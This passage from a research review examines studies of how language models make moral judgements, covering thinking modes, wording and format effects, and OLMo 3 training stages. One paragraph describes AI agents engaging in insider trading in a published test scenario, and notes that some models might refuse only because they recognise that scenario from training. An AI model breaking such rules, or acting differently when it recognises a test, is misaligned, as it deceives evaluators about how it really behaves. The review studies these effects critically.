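Several findings suggest that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers. *Too Categorical to be Human* cites evidence from 2024 that alignment training makes outputs less diverse. The tuned models in Almeida and colleagues' flood experiment also varied less than people did. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues rated the maturity of the moral reasoning in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Each model reasoned at about the same level on every dilemma, a consistency they call "near-robotic" and unlike human judgement.

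A model can also behave consistently because its training data included the test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gave AI agents an opportunity for insider trading, using a scenario that other researchers had already published. Changing details such as names, tools and sentence structure shifted Mistral Small 3.2's rate of rule-breaking by as much as 71 percentage points. Other models never broke the rules in any version. They may reliably refuse insider trading in general, or their training may have taught them to recognise this scenario and refuse.

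The best evidence on the effect of each training stage comes from choices between gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) took checkpoints from the chat and reasoning branches of OLMo 3 and fitted their choices with a standard formula for how people choose between risky options. When the gambles were stated explicitly, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the 7B reasoning model's choices was 1.00, both after supervised tuning and at the end of training. For the chat model, it was 0.80 after supervised tuning, 0.82 after DPO and 0.73 at the end of training.

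Reasoning training was thus associated with much more orderly choices, but models could make such choices without reinforcement learning. Examples of written reasoning in the supervised data may have been enough, or the benefit may come from working through the numbers before choosing. Neither explanation applies easily to judgements about Grace, because blame, unlike a gamble, has no expected value for a model to calculate.

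### Five models with thinking on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) is the most direct test of deliberation. It compared the judgements of five models with thinking on and off, using 100 scenarios that included trolley problems, harmless taboos, and current disputes such as predictive policing. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, giving a verdict on whether the act was permissible and naming the ethical theory that best described its answer. Madur used the majority verdict from each set of three runs.

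| Model | Average reasoning tokens with thinking on | Verdicts that flipped | Theory labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking changed few verdicts, and in every model it changed the label more often than the verdict. It also barely changed overall agreement between the models. Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it.

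The models disagreed on 21 scenarios in instant mode. On those scenarios, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 when the models thought first, but the 95% interval for the increase (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero. The average number of model pairs that agreed on each scenario also rose, from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. That increase had a p-value of 0.026, which would not be significant after correcting for the study's many comparisons. On the other 79 scenarios, all five models had agreed in instant mode. After thinking, a single model disagreed with the other four on four of these scenarios.

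The way Madur sorted the scenarios would create some of this pattern even if thinking had no effect. Agreement can only fall on scenarios where the models already agree, while some of the disagreement on scenarios picked for it is chance and will disappear on a second run. Running instant mode twice would show how much of the change is unrelated to thinking. Across both groups, the models gained roughly 27 agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios and lost 16 on the others, a net gain of about 11 in 1,000.

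The flip rates lack the same comparison. Verdicts varied among the three samples in up to seven of the 100 scenarios for a given model and mode, so a few flips would occur even without a change of mode. The figures also omit the direction of each flip, so nine flips could be nine acts that the model now excuses, nine that it now condemns, or a mixture.

Madur also compared verdicts across ten reworded pairs. Every model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs, with or without thinking. Claude and DeepSeek did so in all ten without thinking and in nine with it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found much less stability when models answered on a multi-point scale. Their most common answer stayed the same across three wordings in only 50 to 75% of dilemmas. The models still ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order, so many of the changes were probably small. Changes that small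 would alter a yes-or-no answer only if the model was already close to the dividing line.

In a further test, Madur varied details such as a person's age, occupation or income in ten sets of three scenarios. With thinking on, the number of sets with mixed verdicts fell from three to one in DeepSeek and from two to one in both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, and stayed at one in Claude and Gemini. Madur concludes that reasoning reduces inconsistency and is a defensible default where fairness matters.

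One of the sets shows why that conclusion is doubtful. A parent steals food in all three versions. In the first, the parent is unemployed and the children have not eaten for two days. In the second, the parent's pay is late. In the third, the parent is a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek excused the first two and condemned the third. The scoring counts this as inconsistency, though most people would call it a sensible distinction. A lower inconsistency score could mean that a model has stopped responding to need. With only ten sets, each drop also depends on just one or two of them.

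The design has other limits. Madur worked alone and wrote the scenarios without an independent check. Many of them are famous cases, so the models may have learned the usual answers. The amount of thinking also differed by a factor of 80, and Claude's 33 tokens are only about a sentence or two. Length alone does not explain how often verdicts changed, since Gemini wrote far more than GPT-5.5 and changed its verdict less often. But Gemini 3 Flash had no true "off" setting, so it was compared at minimal and low thinking. Madur left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because its reasoning could not be set as low as minimal. None of the scenario groups varies belief and outcome separately, so the results show how stable the verdicts are, but not how much weight the models give to each factor.

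### Everyday conflicts and fragile no-fault verdicts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used messier material. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. The table shows how often a verdict changed.

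| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| None (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A small irrelevant edit | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| Retelling from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, with a free answer | 55.0% |

Irrelevant edits changed verdicts no more than repeating the same question did. Shifting the point of view or the format changed them much more, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the question is the main cause of instability.

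The gap between rewording and format is probably smaller than the table suggests. The format tests used a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. In most posts in the full set, the other person was at fault, and those verdicts were the most stable. The posts retold from a new point of view also came with different instructions and answer labels, so their 24.3% reflects changes in both wording and format. The figure for free answers includes mistakes by the model that sorted them into categories. Its exact verdicts often differed from those of human readers, though they matched much better on whether the narrator was to blame.

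When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the text of a post, some verdicts flipped much more often than others. The rate was 54.0% for "no one at fault", 50.6% for "everyone at fault", 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 8.9% for "other person at fault". These rates do not fit the paper's overall flip rate of 12.4%. "Other person at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so the four rates imply an overall rate of at least 18%. Elsewhere the paper gives 30.2% for no-fault verdicts. The order of the verdicts is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

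In one post, a man's girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. She asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, and he asks whether she is sure. Three of the four models found no one at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", without changing what he did, knew or caused. The edit was meant to help him, but three models now blamed him.

This matters for honest mistakes because "no one is at fault" is often the right verdict on them, and it is one of the verdicts that models change most readily. A lenient judge would choose it if Grace trusted a tin marked "sugar", so her accident could be the least stable of the four cases. Suppose the invented model with ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7 rates the accident 1 in one wording and 5 in another, while its other ratings stay the same. Its belief share would be 0.83 in the first wording and 0.50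 in the second. Two studies that each used a single wording could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

However, a no-fault verdict on Reddit usually means that two reasonable people want different things, rather than that someone caused harm through a false belief. When verdicts flipped, they most often became "other person at fault", which also clears the narrator. In Grace's case, that might mean blaming whoever put poison in the tin. Of the flips that followed a change of text, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest changed only the blame given to others.

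Another explanation is that verdicts a model seldom gives tend to be close calls, which are easier to change. A no-fault verdict might be much firmer for a clear accident than for a quarrel about tea. When a model judged the same unedited posts repeatedly, its verdicts varied more on some than on others. Verdicts on the posts that varied most were about twice as likely to flip after an edit as verdicts on the steadier ones. Huang found the same pattern with yes-or-no questions.

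Edits to the text flipped 5,426 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 3,283 away from it, whereas changes of format flipped 395 towards blame and 1,715 away. With no instructions to judge, the models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of answers, down from 38.2%, and gave no verdict in 21.0%. Models may therefore seem more lenient because the prompt leaves out the answer options.

### Reasoning and answer formats

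Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether format affects reasoning models less than ordinary ones. They gave 1,200 texts to four models of each kind in three formats: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system message.

| Reasoning model | Same verdict in all three formats | Ordinary model | Same verdict in all three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 with thinking | 69.2% | Claude 3.7 without thinking | 67.8% |
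| DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% | DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 64.0% | Qwen 2.5 72B | 59.6% |
| o3-mini | 78.4% | GPT-4.1 | 58.9% |

Only the first two pairs share a base model. Their gains are 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, and chance alone could produce a difference of about four points in samples of this size. The Claude pair measures the effect of turning thinking on, while the DeepSeek pair measures the combined effect of reasoning training and written reasoning. R1 also failed to give a usable answer in 9.5% of cases when the explanation had to come first, and those could have been the difficult cases.

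The written reasoning from three of the models suggests why thinking helped so little. It sometimes included checks on the model's own conclusion, such as whether it was being too harsh. On texts where these checks appeared in all three formats, the final verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where no checks appeared. Different models tended to make the checks on the same texts, so checking probably does not cause the instability. Hard cases seem to prompt more reconsideration without leading to a settled answer.

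Asking an ordinary model to explain itself before giving a verdict is also a weak form of deliberation, and it made models more likely to blame everyone or no one. These two verdicts treat an honest mistake in opposite ways, so studies need to count them separately.

### Why different models are hard to compare

In the pairs that share a base model, the reasoning and non-reasoning models give almost equally consistent verdicts. OpenAI's o3-mini is 19.5 points more consistent than GPT-4.1, but the two differ in much besides reasoning, and any of those differences could produce the gap.

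This problem affects how to interpret *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It compared fast, intuitive answers with explicit reasoning on taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. Non-reasoning models gave answers closer to human intuitions. Models with reasoning more often favoured the best overall result or a strict rule, sometimes at the expense of privacy or a person's own choice.

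The study presents this as an effect of reasoning, but it describes differences between both prompts and models. If the models also differed in size or tuning, those differences could explain part of the result. Favouring results and favouring rules are different changes that would often lead to opposite verdicts. A move towards results in trolley problems also would not show a higher outcome weight.

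Evidence on whether reasoning makes models agree more is similarly mixed. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley cases and found that prompting them to reason often made them more decisive and increased disagreement between them. Madur found that reasoning slightly reduced disagreement on disputed cases. The studies used different models, scenarios and ways of producing reasoning, so both findings may be right. Agreement would be weak evidence of good judgement, since models that learned from much of the same text can share the same mistakes.

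Using a single model family removes only some of these differences. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often 12 checkpoints of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers. On one benchmark, the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.9% for the final chat model and 7.6% for the final reasoning model. The paper does not attribute the gap between the last two to reasoning, because the chat and reasoning models were trained on different data and with different aims.

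The same paper shows how much the training tasks can matter. Some OLMo 3 checkpoints were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their unsafe rates were 10.3% after training on following instructions, 25.7% after programming, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after a general set of tasks. Knowing only that a model had reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to predict even whether its unsafe rate will rise or fall. These figures concern safety, and moral verdicts might respond differently.

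Comparisons with base models are further complicated because the solved examples in a few-shot prompt also teach a style. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) dealt with this by prompting each base model twice, once with examples that kept their lists and emphasis and once with the same examples as plain text. The coffee story would need a similar check. If changing only the layout of the examples changed a base model's blame ratings, an equally large difference between the base and tuned models would not be evidence that training had altered the model's judgement.
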